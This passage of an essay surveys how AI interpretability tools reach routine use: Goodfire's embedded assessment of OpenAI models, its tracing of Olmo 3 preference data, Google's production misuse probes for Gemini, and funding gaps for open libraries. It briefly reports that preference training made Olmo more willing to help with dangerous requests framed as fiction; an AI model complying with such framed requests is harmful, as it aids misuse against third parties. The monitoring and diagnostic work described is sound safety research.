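The incident still seems to have created demand. While OpenAI's staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire declined to sell, but in November OpenAI's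 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named it as one of four outside assessors.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to examine OpenAI's models during training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are meant to use them to make the models safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. That is a weakness if the work is judged as an independent assessment, but it is a promising sign for routine use, because people who did not build the tool would be changing models based on its results. The arrangement is three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that OpenAI's researchers have made such changes.

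Goodfire has already demonstrated such work on Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit institute Ai2. Late in training, developers show a model pairs of answers and teach it to prefer one of each pair. This improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with dangerous requests presented as fiction. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged compliance. Goodfire then tested changes aimed at those pairs and measured whether they reduced the problem while preserving the model's other gains.

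The same method predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours the data will strengthen. It showed that Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This behaviour was unimportant, but nobody would have thought to test for it. An engineer can check the result as she would a bug fix, by changing the data, training again and measuring the behaviour. Goodfire's researchers ran the experiment to develop their method, so it was not routine use. It would become routine if Ai2's staff ran the check before each release and changed the data because of it.

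Google's probes come closest to passing the whole test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the research informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes look for signs of attempted misuse. They need little compute because they read activations that the model computes anyway, and a slower classifier that needs more compute can handle the doubtful cases. The people who operate the service depend on the results every day, whether or not they know how a probe works. Outside the laboratories, Goodfire reported in October 2025 that the Japanese internet company Rakuten was using probes on sparse-autoencoder features to find personal details in customers' messages.

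Probes are among the oldest and simplest methods in any interpretability library. They came into daily use because a probe outputs a single number that another program can act on, and because a team can measure its errors on labelled examples before relying on it. A list of features or a written description of an activation has neither advantage.

### Specialists and ordinary developers

Apart from the probes, nearly all of this work depends on specialists who answer other people's questions. For example, a safety team asks why a model behaved oddly, and an interpretability researcher spends days finding out. Specialists can use a tool routinely, as Facebook's security engineers did with the analyser Zoncolan, but this gives the tool a few dozen demanding users in each company rather than thousands of ordinary ones.

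An ordinary developer who runs a probe in production does not need an interpretability library either. Running an existing probe takes a few lines of code in the serving software, and the developer sees the result as an alert or a blocked request. The use of probes in production could therefore grow greatly without adding any TransformerLens users.

Plain-language explanations might change who investigates models. Anthropic presents them as a way to make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, and a developer can read them without learning what a feature is. But professional data scientists trusted SHAP charts they could not explain, and a fluent sentence is even easier to believe than a chart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check their explanations with other interpretability techniques, but a developer in a hurry probably wouldn't.

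### Whether the money reaches the open libraries

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than 500 times the $9 million grant that funds NDIF, the shared service for experiments on open models. By 2026 there is clearly demand and money for interpretability, but most of the money goes to salaries and private platforms, because the customers want to understand models that outsiders cannot load.

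Interpretability researchers inside AI companies and users of open-source libraries don't benefit from each other's bug fixes. When a researcher at Anthropic finds that a tool reads the wrong activation in Claude, she fixes Anthropic's code, and the maintainers of TransformerLens never hear about it. When those maintainers correct their handling of Llama's rotary position embeddings, the fix doesn't help researchers working on Claude. The companies' most demanding interpretability users, who are the most likely to notice subtle errors, mostly report problems to their colleagues rather than to the libraries' maintainers. PyTorch avoided this split because Facebook ran the public code in its own products.

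Laboratories and companies do release some of this work. Google published the sparse autoencoders for Gemma that both Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested, so the sharpest criticism of the method depended on a company's decision to share them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code along with finished versions for popular open models. In *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved way of reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, and published the code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia that uses an open Qwen model.

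That last project came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, as did Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons. Fellows work largely on open models, so outsiders can use what they produce, and the fellows run into some of the same faults as everyone else. Fellowships are the most direct way for a laboratory's money to reach public tools. But fellowships end, and the many methods they release can add to the work of open-library maintainers without bringing them more help.

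People also carry knowledge between laboratories, companies and open-source projects. Nanda went from Anthropic to TransformerLens to Google DeepMind, and Cammarata worked at OpenAI before Goodfire. These moves spread ideas about what a good tool should do, but they can also take maintainers away from open-source libraries, since a laboratory can pay far more than a library with no funder.

Goodfire's two projects differ in how much outsiders can check, because the models differ in how much is public. Ai2 published Olmo's data, its intermediate versions and the recipe used to train it. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, says his team therefore "didn't have to guess" which part of the training caused an effect. Outsiders can examine the same examples and dispute the conclusion. Goodfire has also promised to publish what it learns at OpenAI, but readers will have to trust its account of what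 the activations showed.
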